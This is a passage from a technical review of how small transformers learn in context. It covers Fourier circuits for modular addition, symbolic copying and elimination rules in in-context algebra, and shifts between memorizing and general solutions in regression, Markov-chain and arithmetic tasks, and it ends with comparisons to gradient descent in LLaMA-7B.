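The input encoding also affected how many frequencies the networks used. With one-hot inputs, a network with one hidden layer learned all the available frequencies (29 for p = 59). Adding a trainable embedding layer or more depth reduced the number to a handful. One-hot vectors and trainable embeddings identify the numbers equally well, and McCracken and colleagues do not know what causes the difference.

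Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, made a stronger claim: the clock does not occur in practice. They modeled the input to each neuron in the first feed-forward layer as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where φ and ψ are phases that training determines. They proved that if φ = ψ in every neuron, the inputs to a group of neurons with the same frequency form a disc, as in the pizza. If the phases are independent, they form a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps the positions of a and b separate.

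They then examined 703 trained networks of four designs. The phases mostly matched in networks that added the two embeddings directly and in transformers with either constant or learned attention. One of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock also contained the disc. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side produced the torus. How a network combined its inputs thus affected the geometry more than whether it learned its attention weights.

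The disc is compatible with the formulas for adding angles, because the feed-forward layer can produce the products after its nonlinear step. It does contradict the idea that attention has already added the angles by then. Networks that share a geometry at one point can still differ in their overall computation. Zhong and colleagues found that keeping only three circles left the network with learned attention at 100% accuracy but reduced the one with constant attention to 91%.

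Whether the two methods count as one algorithm depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues allow for different implementations of one general method, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the implementations are nearly the same too. Both groups agree that the networks store Fourier features, which represent numbers as waves or positions on circles.

### Variable names for fixed numbers

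A network can learn a Fourier circuit even when symbols change meaning. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 with variables that received new values in every sequence. A sequence might contain the assignments c = 1, b = 17 and a = 42, then the query b + 19, whose answer is 36.

The network first used attention to look up each variable's value, as an induction head does. Its feed-forward layer then added the two numbers with Fourier features, in the same way whether the problem contained variables or only numbers. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this part of the network and gave it pairs of numbers directly, it was right 99.94% of the time.

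In this task, only the variable names change meaning. The token for 17 always means 17, so the network can store the number's position on a circle and use it after looking up the variable.

### Assigning every symbol afresh

*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) removed the fixed number tokens as well. Its sequences contain products from groups. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into one, an identity element that leaves the others unchanged, and an inverse for every element. The integers modulo n form a cyclic group under addition, and the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon form a dihedral group. The order of the two elements often changes the product in a dihedral group, but never in a cyclic one.

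The training data used the cyclic groups with 3 to 10 elements and the dihedral groups with 6, 8 and 10. For each sequence, the researchers drew one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total and randomly assigned each element one of 16 symbols. They then wrote out 200 products, or facts, such as "mk = g". The main model had four layers with eight attention heads each and learned to predict the next token.

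A short sequence is enough to show the rules that Todd and colleagues investigated. Suppose that g, k and m stand for 0, 1 and 2 under addition modulo 3, and that the model has seen only two facts:

mk = g, gk = k.

| Query | Answer | Rule | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| mk | g | Copying | The same fact appears in the sequence |
| km | g | Commutative copying | The fact with its two symbols swapped appears |
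| gm | m | Identity | gk = k shows that g is the identity |
| kk | m | Elimination by cancellation | mk = g rules out g, and gk = k rules out k |

The last rule, elimination, relies on the cancellation law, by which different elements multiplied by the same element give different results. For example, if mk is g, then kk cannot also be g. Elimination also assumes that no other symbols belong to the group, which is reasonable only after the model has seen enough facts.

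A fifth rule uses associativity. If the sequence also contained kk = m, a model could work out that mm = m(kk) = (mk)k = gk = k. Unlike the other rules, this one requires the model to chain several facts together.

### Accuracy and coverage

Todd and colleagues built a separate test for each rule. They included the facts the rule needed in the sequences and removed exact duplicates and swapped versions of the query that would have revealed the answer. The table shows accuracy for different numbers of facts.

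| Rule | 5 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 92% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity | 94% | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Elimination | 57% | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | 65% | 60% | 57% | 40% |

Elimination is therefore less reliable in long sequences, probably because the model can copy the answer to about 90% of ordinary queries once it has seen 200 facts, so training gives it little practice with other rules at that length. Long sequences from a small group also very rarely omit the queried product. The associativity score also varied between training runs. In a comparison of network sizes, it ranged from 52% to 88% among models that had learned the task well, with no consistent relation to depth.

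Todd and colleagues also wrote a program for each rule and counted how many queries the rules could solve. They applied the rules in the order shown, so each figure includes only queries that the earlier rules did not solve. The figures cover sequences of different lengths.

| Rule | Random training sequences | Sequences that rule out copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 67.9% | None |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | None |
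| Identity | 4.2% | 28.7% |
| Elimination | 2.7% | 39.1% |
| Associativity | 3.6% | 16.9% |
| All rules together | 90.4% | 84.7% |
| Accuracy of the model | 92.4% | 87.3% |

The values in the last two rows are close, but the model may not solve the same queries as the rules. If it solved only 60% of the associativity cases, as in the targeted test, the rules would account for about 78% of the queries in the last column, about nine points below the model's accuracy. Some of the difference could come from lucky guesses after the model has eliminated most candidates, or from rules that nobody has identified.

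### Evidence from interventions

Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's internal vectors. To find the source of copying, Todd and colleagues took the output of one attention head from a sequence where copying was possible and inserted it into a sequence where copying was impossible. For one head in the last layer, this raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head was the main source of commutative copying, with an average effect of 0.48.

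This head copies the symbol it attends to, whether or not that symbol is the right answer. In dihedral groups, swapping two elements often changes their product. When only the swapped fact was available in these groups, the symbol the head promoted most was the one it attended to most in 97% of cases, but it was correct in only 32.5%. Other parts of the model must therefore correct the head's mistakes.

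In the identity rule, one head promotes both symbols in the query, and the copying head suppresses the one that earlier facts have shown to be the identity. Todd and colleagues found a direction in the last layer's attention output that controls this promotion. When they shifted the output along this direction, the model answered with one of the two query symbols in 99.2% of cases where neither was the identity. When they also inserted a false fact that made the symbol on the left look like the identity, the model answered with the symbol on the right 96.1% of the time.

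For elimination, several heads find earlier facts that share a symbol with the query and lower the scores of those facts' answers. The researchers trained a 16-dimensional projection to isolate the part of the attention output that represents the set of symbols in the group. Transferring this part between sequences changed the model's answer as predicted in more than 99% of cases. This is somewhat weaker evidence than the test of the copying head, because the researchers optimized the projection to produce the predicted answers.

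### Transfer to unseen groups

The model was also nearly perfect on the three eight-element groups that were absent from training. It therefore cannot be relying only on stored multiplication tables for the training groups, or only on positions on a single circle, which suit cyclic groups but not all of the new ones.

The model was also tested on structures that satisfy only some of the group laws. It did well on a semigroup, which is associative but need not have an identity or inverses. On quasigroups, where cancellation holds but associativity may not, it reached at most 50% on queries it could not answer by copying. Its accuracy on quasigroups rose to as much as 100% when elimination left only one possible answer, so the elimination rule carries over to them. Accuracy was close to zero on magmas, whose operation need not follow any law. This is expected, because the other products in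 an arbitrary magma give no information about a missing one.

### Whether changing meanings cause the difference

Todd and colleagues attribute the symbolic rules to the symbols' lack of fixed meanings. This follows partly from the task's design, because if a symbol is about equally likely to stand for any element, its embedding cannot usefully store one element's position on a circle.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, make a related argument about relabelings that leave the training data statistically unchanged. When every relabeling does this, only relations between tokens matter, such as whether two tokens are the same. Fixed associations rule out some relabelings. In addition modulo 113, for instance, multiplying every number by 3 preserves all the sums, but swapping only 5 and 6 does not, so the network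 can learn something specific about how 5 relates to 6.

Musat and colleagues prove that an attention-only model whose weights initially depend only on such relations keeps this property throughout training. The proof covers tasks such as finding and copying an earlier token, but not group multiplication. It also does not establish whether a model could infer the symbols' meanings and then arrange them on a circle within a single sequence.

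A more basic problem with the comparison to modular addition is that the two setups differ in much more than the meaning of their symbols. The network of Nanda and colleagues learned one group of 113 elements and was given one sum at a time, with no other facts in its context. The model of Todd and colleagues had more layers, worked with eleven small groups and could copy about 80% of its answers from the context. A copying head would be useful there even if the symbols had fixed meanings.

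In a matched control, researchers would train two models with the same architecture, groups, sequence lengths and share of copyable queries. One would receive a new assignment of symbols in every sequence and the other the same assignment throughout. The eleven training groups have 76 elements in total and there are only 16 symbols, so the researchers would have to choose groups that fit the vocabulary. The groups would also have to be large enough for the researchers to withhold some products from training, because a model with fixed symbols could otherwise memorize the whole table. The researchers would then look for Fourier features and the symbolic rules in both models.

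Todd and colleagues report no such run, and none of the other experiments described here includes one. Todd and colleagues did vary how many groups each sequence mixed, which also changes how often copying works, but the symbols changed meaning in all of those runs. In the in-context task used by He and colleagues, number tokens have fixed meanings and the models still developed circular representations, so having to infer a rule from context does not by itself prevent them. The comparison is only partial because that task differs from group multiplication in other ways.

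Even a matched control would change the task as well as the representation. If the symbols have fixed meanings, the best predictor can ignore the context once it has learned the table, but if the meanings change, it needs the context for every answer. The control could show that changing meanings cause the symbolic rules to develop, but not whether changing meanings have this effect directly or by making the context necessary.

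### The same examples in a different arrangement

The arrangement of examples can change a model's computation even when every number token keeps its meaning. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, used the function

y = b^(a^x) mod 59,

where a and b stay the same within a sequence and the model has to infer them. With a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, the inner power is 8, and 6⁸ is 4 modulo 59.

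One model trained on sequences that gave examples of a^x, then b^x, then the full function. The other trained on sequences that each contained only one kind of function. The two training sets had matching individual examples and loss weights, so the main difference was which examples appeared in the same sequence.

The first model could answer the full function before seeing any example of it, even for new combinations of a and b. It also made fewer errors than the second model later in the sequence. Linear probes could recover b and the intermediate power from the first model's middle layers, but much less well from the second model. The intermediate power can differ from the first subtask's answer because exponents here repeat every 58 steps, not every 59. For 2⁶ = 64, the subtask's answer is 5 but the exponent needed is 6.

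Lee and colleagues then gave the first kind of model misleading sequences, in which the full function used different values of a and b from the preceding examples. Models trained with ten examples of each subtask and four of the full function failed, and further examples of the full function did not help. Models trained with four examples of each subtask and sixteen of the full function improved slightly as they saw more examples. They seem to have used the subtasks for the first answer and then learned partly from examples of the full function.

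This comparison is better controlled than the one between modular addition and in-context algebra, but the arrangement still changes the information in the context, since only the model with the subtasks has any information about a and b before the first example of the full function. The evidence about internal computation is also weaker than for the copying head, because probes show that a value is present in the network, not that the network uses it. The misleading sequences do show that the answers depend on the earlier subtasks, but they don't identify the circuit that connects them.

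## Findings that recur across different tasks

A finding that appears in regression, Markov chains and modular arithmetic is less likely to depend on how any one task presents its data. The best-studied candidate for such a finding is a shift in what models learn as the number of distinct training rules grows. A model trained on few rules memorizes them and identifies which one produced the current sequence, while a model trained on many estimates the rule from the examples and can also handle rules it has never seen.

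### Regression with a fixed set of rules

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, traced this shift in noisy regression with eight-coordinate inputs and up to 16 examples. Before training, they drew M weight vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution, and every training sequence then used one of them. The best predictor for such data knows all M vectors and averages them, giving vector w_i a weight proportional to

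exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²),

where σ² is the noise variance. Vectors that fit the examples closely therefore count most. For new vectors from the same Gaussian, the best predictor is ridge regression.

Suppose the inputs have one coordinate, the only training rules are w = 1 and w = −1, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.2, the memorizing predictor gives the two rules weights of 0.83 and 0.17 and estimates w as 0.66. Ridge regression estimates 0.16. If the true value is 0.2, further examples move the ridge estimate toward 0.2 but move the memorizing predictor's estimate toward 1, the nearer of the two training rules.

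The main model, with eight layers, matched the memorizing predictor up to about 64 rules and then moved gradually toward ridge regression as the number of rules grew. Raventós and colleagues looked for a sharper boundary by adding training sequences without adding rules. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, the extra data made the model more like the memorizing predictor. Above that threshold, it moved the model closer to ridge regression, although memorizing would have given a lower training loss.

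A model that stores its rules imprecisely might also do fairly well on new ones. To test this explanation, Raventós and colleagues replaced each rule in the memorizing predictor with a narrow Gaussian centered on it, and chose the width that worked best on new rules. At moderate numbers of rules, the transformer still did better than this modified predictor.

The threshold depended on the network and its training. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 rules for a smaller four-layer model, and it rose when that model had more layers or wider embeddings. Stronger weight decay lowered it. The threshold also grew roughly in proportion to the input dimension, from about 2¹⁴ rules for 8 coordinates to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. In Letey's linear-attention model, 8 coordinates require only about 8 rules instead of 16,000.

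### Mixtures of Markov chains

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, looked for the same shift in Markov chains. Before training, they drew between 4 and 2,048 transition tables over ten symbols, and they generated each 512-symbol training sequence from one of these tables. Their two-layer transformers moved between four strategies, which differ in the statistics they use and in whether they rely on stored tables.

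| | Symbol frequencies | Transitions between symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Stored tables | Average the training tables, weighted by how well their long-run frequencies fit | Average the training tables, weighted by how well their transition probabilities fit |
| Current sequence only | Predict each symbol from its frequency so far | Count which symbols have followed the current one |

Park and colleagues distinguished the columns by shuffling the symbols in a sequence, which preserves their frequencies but destroys the transitions. They distinguished the rows by giving the model sequences from a new table and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of random tables.

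In models trained for 839 steps, the error on new chains fell slowly as the number of training chains rose to 64, then dropped abruptly. Beyond that point, the models did almost as well on new chains as on training chains.

With two symbols instead of ten, counting transitions almost never became the main strategy, even with 2,048 training chains. A two-symbol transition table has only two independent probabilities, compared with 90 for ten symbols, so it is much easier to memorize. With 2,048 tables, neighboring ones also differ by only about 0.02 in each probability. Retrieving stored tables and counting transitions should then give similar predictions, so the distinction between them matters less.

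Changing the tokenization removed one of the four strategies from the course of training. When each token represented a transition as well as the last symbol, models no longer went through a stage of choosing stored tables by symbol frequency. This recoding adds no information to the sequence, but it makes counting tokens equivalent to counting transitions, so a model doesn't first have to learn an attention head that looks back one place.

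Quadrupling the embedding width raised the number of chains needed for transition counting 16-fold, to 1,024. Park and colleagues suggest that the wider model memorizes the training tables faster. They note that an earlier classification study found the opposite effect of width, and warn against treating any such result as universal without tests in other settings.

### Rules in modular arithmetic

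He and colleagues trained a six-layer model on rules of the form ax + by mod 29. With fewer than about 256 of the 841 rules and enough training inputs, the model could apply familiar rules to new inputs but could not solve unseen rules. At about 256 rules, it began to solve unseen rules and its accuracy on the training rules fell, which is consistent with a change of method. A two-layer model went directly from memorizing its training data to solving unseen rules.

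Models of different depths solved the unseen rules in different ways. The two-layer model used ratio matching, which works when the query is a multiple of an earlier input. For example, if (2, 1) gives 11, then (4, 2) must give 22. The four-layer model began with this method but learned to combine examples when it had more of them. In the first section's example, (2, 1) gives 11, (1, 4) gives 23 and the query is (6, 2). Modulo 29, the query equals eight times (1, 4) minus (2, 1), so the answer is 8 × 23 − 11 = 173, which is 28 modulo 29. This is the modular counterpart of solving a noiseless regression problem by writing the query as a combination of the example inputs.

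Ratio matching is much more limited. For a prime modulus of 29, the non-zero inputs fall into 30 groups of multiples, and one example covers only one group. Ten random examples cover about 29% of the possible queries on average, and 31 examples cover about 65%. Two models can therefore both pass the threshold for unseen rules but differ in method and in how well they use the context.

Training succeeded only with carefully arranged data. He and colleagues chose the training rules in sets of four that form rectangles in the table of coefficients, included every rule equally often in each batch, and used the same inputs for every rule. With independently sampled batches, the models could not learn any of the rules. Regression needs no such arrangement, so the figure of 256 depends on this training procedure as well as on the task.

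Qchohi and Rossi used the same kind of arrangement and trained models on 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 rules. The models became accurate on unseen rules with familiar inputs when trained on 256 rules. They solved unseen rules with unseen inputs only at the highest numbers of rules, and this also depended on the share of inputs used in training.

Qchohi and Rossi also measured epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right weights. They sampled several plausible sets of weights and compared the resulting predictions. If half the sampled networks answer 3 with near certainty and the other half answer 5 with near certainty, epistemic uncertainty is one bit, but if every network gives 3 and 5 equal probability, it is zero because the predictions are identical. During training, epistemic uncertainty peaked before accuracy on new data rose, and it collapsed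 as the model generalized. It can therefore be used to detect the onset of generalization without correct answers for the test data.

To explain the delay, Qchohi and Rossi analyzed ordinary Bayesian linear regression with one fixed rule. In this model, uncertainty peaks later on new data than on training data, and the gap grows sharply as the number of dimensions approaches the number of examples. With a weak prior, raising the ratio of dimensions to examples from 0.25 to 0.81 makes the gap about 83 times as long. The analysis links uncertainty to delayed generalization, but its model has no context and only one rule, so it cannot explain why the transformer needs 256 rules.

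### How far the thresholds agree

The shift goes in the same direction in all three tasks, but the number of rules at which it occurs varies widely. The table also includes *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, which repeats the regression experiment with a two-layer model.

| Study | Task and network | Number of training rules | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
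| Raventós and colleagues | Regression, eight layers | 16,384 to 32,768 | More training data brings the model closer to ridge regression |
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression, four layers | 2,048 to 4,096 | The same |
| *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | Regression, two layers | 128 to 362 | The fully trained model resembles ridge regression |
| Park and colleagues | Markov chains with ten symbols, two layers | About 64 | Error on new chains drops abruptly |
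| Park and colleagues | The same, with wider embeddings | About 1,024 | Transition counting appears |
| He and colleagues | Arithmetic modulo 29, six layers | About 256 of 841 | Unseen rules become solvable |

The two-layer and eight-layer regression models were given inputs of the same dimension and the same number of examples, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of about 50 or more. The studies used different networks and noise levels, but they also defined the threshold differently. The eight-layer model had already begun to depart from the memorizing predictor at about 64 rules, well below the number at which extra data no longer moved it back toward that predictor. Expressing the thresholds as percentages of all possible rules would not make the tasks comparable either, because 256 rules are 30% of the rules modulo 29, whereas the number of possible regression rules is infinite.

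### General solutions that fade

A model can also learn a general solution and lose it later in training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* examined this in models trained on between one and 32,768 rules. With 16 to 128 rules, the error on new rules fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose as the model came to resemble the memorizing predictor. With 182 or 256 rules, the rise was partial. With 362 or more, the model stayed close to ridge regression until training ended.

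The researchers recorded the models' predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training and found the main directions in which these predictions varied. One direction separated ridge regression from memorization, although the analysis had included neither predictor. As the number of rules grew toward the threshold, the models took a longer detour toward ridge regression. The two leading directions captured only 27.5% of the variation.

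To explain the detour, the researchers borrowed a result from Bayesian statistics. After n training samples, the log-odds in favor of ridge regression over memorization are roughly

n(ℓ_mem − ℓ_ridge) + (λ_mem − λ_ridge) log n,

where ℓ is a solution's loss and λ its complexity. Suppose that memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 but raises the complexity by 10. After 1,000 samples the total is −10 + 69 = 59, which favors ridge regression. After 10,000 samples it is −100 + 92 = −8, which favors memorization. The simpler solution comes first because the advantage in complexity grows only with the logarithm of n.

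The researchers estimated λ for trained networks from how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. As expected, the estimates for memorizing models increased with the number of rules and passed the value for ridge regression around the point where transience began. They stopped increasing above 32 rules, possibly because the models had not fully memorized their rules. The formula also implies that models should always memorize eventually, but those above the threshold kept using ridge regression. This could be due to limited capacity, too little training, or differences between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but the researchers did not establish which.

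Transience appeared in the other tasks too. With 128 Markov chains, the error on new chains fell at about 600 steps and then rose again, while the error on training chains did not rise again. Park and colleagues expressed the models' predictions as weighted averages of the four strategies. Weights fitted only to sequences from training chains correctly predicted how the error on new chains would change. The researchers could also reconstruct the training tables from feed-forward neurons after a model had returned to retrieval, but not while it was counting transitions. In the modular task, a six-layer model trained on 256 rules lost its general solution, but a four-layer model kept it.

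A model can lose generality even when every training sequence has a new rule. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a small regression model this way. It first learned the best answer that ignores the context, then a robust form of in-context learning, and later specialized to the training distribution. Their small language model also developed in stages, but the content of the stages depended on the task. It learned pairs of words, then longer common phrases, and finally induction heads.

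### One formula for three tasks

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to describe both the thresholds and the transience with one formula. They applied it to regression, to a classification task and to a task of predicting the colors of balls drawn from an urn. In each case, they drew D rules from a continuous distribution and trained only on those. (In the classification task, a "rule" is an item with its label.)

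They treat a transformer's prediction as a weighted average of two predictors. The memorizing predictor M knows the D training rules, and the general predictor G knows only the distribution they came from:

prediction = p·M + (1 − p)·G, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

The quantity η depends on the number of training steps N and the number of rules D:

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β.

ΔL is the general predictor's loss on the training rules minus the memorizing predictor's. The last term stands for log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the lengths of the shortest programs for the memorizing and general predictors. Nobody can compute these lengths exactly, so the researchers compressed each predictor's code and data with several standard compressors and used the smallest file size. The exponent α describes how training progress slows, β determines how strongly complexity counts against a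 predictor, and γ sets the scale of the loss term. The researchers fitted these three numbers to the transformers' predictions.

With the invented values α = 0.5, γ = 1, a loss difference of 0.1 and a complexity term of 10, the formula becomes η = 0.1√N − 10. The memorizing predictor's share p is then 12% after 6,400 steps, 50% after 10,000 and 88% after 14,400. If additional rules double the complexity term and halve the loss difference, p doesn't reach 50% until 160,000 steps, 16 times as many. A model trained for 50,000 steps would then seem to have passed a threshold, although it would eventually memorize if trained for longer.

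The formula fitted well. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated its three numbers from part of the data from 11 training runs, then predicted the transformer's behavior at other training times and numbers of rules. Across 72 comparisons with different network widths, context lengths and dimensions, the average R² was 0.97 for regression, the average agreement with the transformer was 0.92 for classification, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns. As predicted, the time until memorization took over in the urn task grew more than proportionally with the number of rules. The last two measured times were later than predicted, which they attribute to their learning-rate schedule.

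Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the finding that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to the general predictor. In their urn experiments, models trained on many rules still moved slowly toward memorization. Raventós and colleagues did not see this in regression models trained for up to two million steps. In those regression experiments, the time at which a model came closest to ridge regression grew only as M^0.47 over most of the range below the threshold, where M is the number of rules. Growth was faster in the urn task, but the two results are compatible because the time of closest approach marks the start of the change, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured its halfway point. The timing of transience therefore depends on how researchers define it.

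Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Raventós and colleagues call the general solution non-Bayesian because it is not the best predictor for the finite set of training rules. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is the best predictor for the distribution those rules were drawn from, and that learning it can be rational for a network biased toward simple solutions. This bias differs from the preference for simple rules discussed earlier, which came from the mixture of rules in the training data.

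The good fit shows that behavior in the three tasks has the same form, but the values of α, β and γ depend on the task and the network. For example, β fell as the feed-forward layers became wider. The formula also allows only two strategies, so it would have to be extended to cover the four in the Markov task.

In all three tasks, the researchers also draw a finite set of rules from a simple distribution and use every rule equally often. The memorizing predictor then has the lower training loss, but its description grows with every added rule, while the general predictor's description stays short. This trade-off results partly from how the data are generated. It could take a different form if some rules were much more common than others, or if no short description covered all of them.

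### Bursts, rare classes and changing labels

In their experiments with handwritten characters, Chan and colleagues varied how often and in what patterns items appeared. In most of their training data, each class of characters had a fixed label, so a model could either memorize the label or copy it from another example of the class in the context. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight examples belonged to the same class as the query and three belonged to another class, so a model could not find the answer by picking the most common label.

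A larger share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, as did greater variation among the images in a class. Rotating and mirroring the characters to create 12,800 classes strengthened in-context learning further. Adding classes thus had an effect similar to adding rules in the other tasks, but here the in-context solution only has to copy a label. In some runs, in-context learning appeared early and then declined, an early example of transience.

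With all classes equally common, no model was good at both memorizing classes and learning new ones from context. One model could do both when class frequencies followed Zipf's law, where the second most common class is half as frequent as the first and the third is a third as frequent. It memorized the ten most common classes and used the context for new ones, but it never memorized the rare classes. The result also depended on the architecture, since recurrent networks of the same size did not learn in context from the same data.

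Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, later trained transformers on the same kind of data. They also found that in-context and in-weight learning could coexist under a Zipfian distribution, but only in a narrow range of conditions, and neither reached its best performance. Increasing the image encoder's embedding size from 64 to 512 almost eliminated in-context learning, even though another layer reduced the vectors to 64 entries before they reached the transformer. They suspect that a model ignores the context when a single image vector is informative enough to solve the training task.

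By contrast, making the transformer itself deeper, with 12 layers instead of four, improved in-context learning and worsened in-weights learning. Whether a larger network memorizes more therefore depends on which part of it grows, although the Markov and regression results might suggest that larger networks always do. Chen and colleagues also built a model that encodes the context and the query along separate pathways, and it was good at both kinds of learning. The conflict between the two thus depends partly on the architecture and is not inevitable for data of this kind.

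### A proof for lookup tasks

Musat and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for some of these effects. They study a broad family of tasks in which a model receives short blocks of tokens and must find the relevant one. For example, if the model sees the pairs "k m" and "r s" and then k, it should answer m. The family also includes tasks that require several look-ups in a row and tasks that require matching a longer history, as in higher-order Markov chains.

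The proof depends on the relabeling symmetry from the previous section. If some tokens have memorized partners, the symmetry covers only relabelings that keep partners together, and the pairs must be interchangeable. Blocks must also appear at random distances from each other. Rare tokens, which have no memorized partner, get new random embeddings in every sequence, so they have no stored meaning, like the symbols in the in-context algebra task.

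Under these conditions, a model that starts in a small subspace of weights stays there. For two layers with one head each, this subspace has 28 dimensions. Four come from the first head, which can compare tokens directly or through their stored partners, and positions directly or with a shift of one place. Another 16 come from the second layer, where the query and the key can each use either the original token or the information copied by the first head, giving four versions of each comparison. The output layer contributes the other eight.

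Only four of the 28 dimensions changed substantially in training. Three of them form an induction head, in which the first layer attends to the previous token, the second layer finds a match, and the output layer reads the answer. The fourth produces a token's memorized partner directly. It developed first and thereby weakened the training signal for the induction head. Once memorization works well, this signal shrinks to a fraction

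f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

of its original strength, where f_r is the share of rare tokens and f_v is how often a common token has a different partner from usual. With f_r = 0.2 and f_v = 0.1, the fraction is 0.28. More rare tokens or more changing associations strengthen the signal, in line with the effects of rare classes and changing labels on handwritten characters.

Musat and colleagues also prove that repeating the relevant block b times multiplies the signal by b, which would explain the effect of bursts. The proof assumes that irrelevant blocks greatly outnumber relevant ones. In Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences, three of the eight examples were relevant, so the theorem supports the direction of the effect there but not its size.

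The main theorem covers only models that start inside the subspace, so it does not prove that training draws other models into it. The evidence for that is experimental. Models with ordinary random weights became aligned with the subspace as they trained, and training restricted to the four important dimensions closely reproduced the course of normal training. The proof also uses the average gradient over all possible data, fixed value matrices and mutually perpendicular embeddings, and its main version leaves out feed-forward layers and normalization.

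Look-ups in Markov chains fit this framework if every sequence has a new table, because relabeling the symbols then leaves the distribution unchanged. A limited set of stored tables generally breaks this symmetry, as do number tokens with fixed meanings. Regression inputs are not discrete tokens, so the framework does not cover them. The theorem unifies many forms of copying, but it does not explain the shift from memorized to general rules in all three toy tasks.

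Even when the symmetry holds, the circuit a model learns can depend on its initial weights. A three-layer model with one head per layer can build an induction head from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the initial weights and found regions of values that led to each circuit, with sharp boundaries between some of the regions. A large initial weight sometimes favored a circuit that did not use it, apparently by helping one competing circuit suppress another.

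## Comparisons with pretrained language models

The networks in the previous sections learned from data that researchers had designed. Developers choose a language model's tokenizer, but not how the trained model represents numbers, words or rules internally. Three findings from toy tasks have close counterparts in pretrained language models: learning by gradient descent, copying with induction heads, and addition on circles.

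### Gradient descent in regression and in language

According to Dherin and colleagues, a prominent hypothesis is that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent. The best evidence for it comes from linear attention trained on regression. Even in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments, softmax attention matched gradient descent less exactly than linear attention did, and deeper linear models matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs.

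In 2023, Dai and colleagues extended the claim to GPT-style language models. They started from the same identity as the regression theory, that a gradient step on a linear layer has the form of linear attention, with the inputs as keys and the errors as values. The reverse is much less informative, because one can read any linear-attention sum Σ_i v_i (k_i·q) as a change of weights, even if the values v_i are not the errors of any predictor.

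Language prompts also differ from regression prompts, in which enough noiseless examples determine the answer. In the translation example from the first section, the pairs for *maison* and *chat* do not determine what *chien* means. The model must have learned during pretraining that it means *dog*, and the examples only indicate that the task is translation.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that the toy results support only the claim that, for a given task, some set of weights makes a transformer carry out gradient descent. In their view, the results do not support the broader claim that in-context learning in any pretrained transformer is equivalent to gradient descent on any well-defined task. They concede that this broader claim may be too strong to be a reasonable hypothesis.

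One of their arguments is that LLaMA's key and query matrices are far less sparse than those in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B. This is weak evidence because sparsity depends on the basis. Rotating the internal vectors of a linear-attention layer and adjusting the weights to match removes the zeros without changing any prediction.

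Shen and colleagues have a better argument, based on the order of the examples. Gradient descent on a batch averages over the examples, so their order doesn't matter. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied more than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with optimizers that can respond to order. This rules out in-context learning being exactly equivalent to batch gradient descent. It does not show a difference between language models and toy models in general, since any deep transformer that reads from left to right can respond to order.

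### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

The main experiment compared LLaMA-7B given one to eight examples in its prompt with LLaMA-7B trained on the same examples for 200 epochs and tested without them in the prompt. The four datasets covered news topics, sentiment and logical inference between sentences. Because the toy theory concerns a small implicit model inside the network, Shen and colleagues also tried training only the value matrix of a single middle or late layer.

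Prompting and fine-tuning were compared on accuracy, the overlap between their ten most probable next tokens, and how well the probabilities of the shared tokens agreed. They differed clearly on all three. On the last two measures, their outputs agreed less with each other than the outputs of the same prompt with its examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 36% and 49%. With 512 examples it reached 65% to 75%, comparable to prompting with far fewer.

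Part of the low overlap reflects how unstable fine-tuning is on so few examples, since models fine-tuned with different learning rates and epochs also overlapped little with one another. The toy theory also has each layer take one step on a small regression model, which is very different from training a language model for 200 epochs. The experiment counts against an equivalence with ordinary fine-tuning, but it leaves open whether some other small set of weights behaves as the theory describes, because Shen and colleagues could not search them all.

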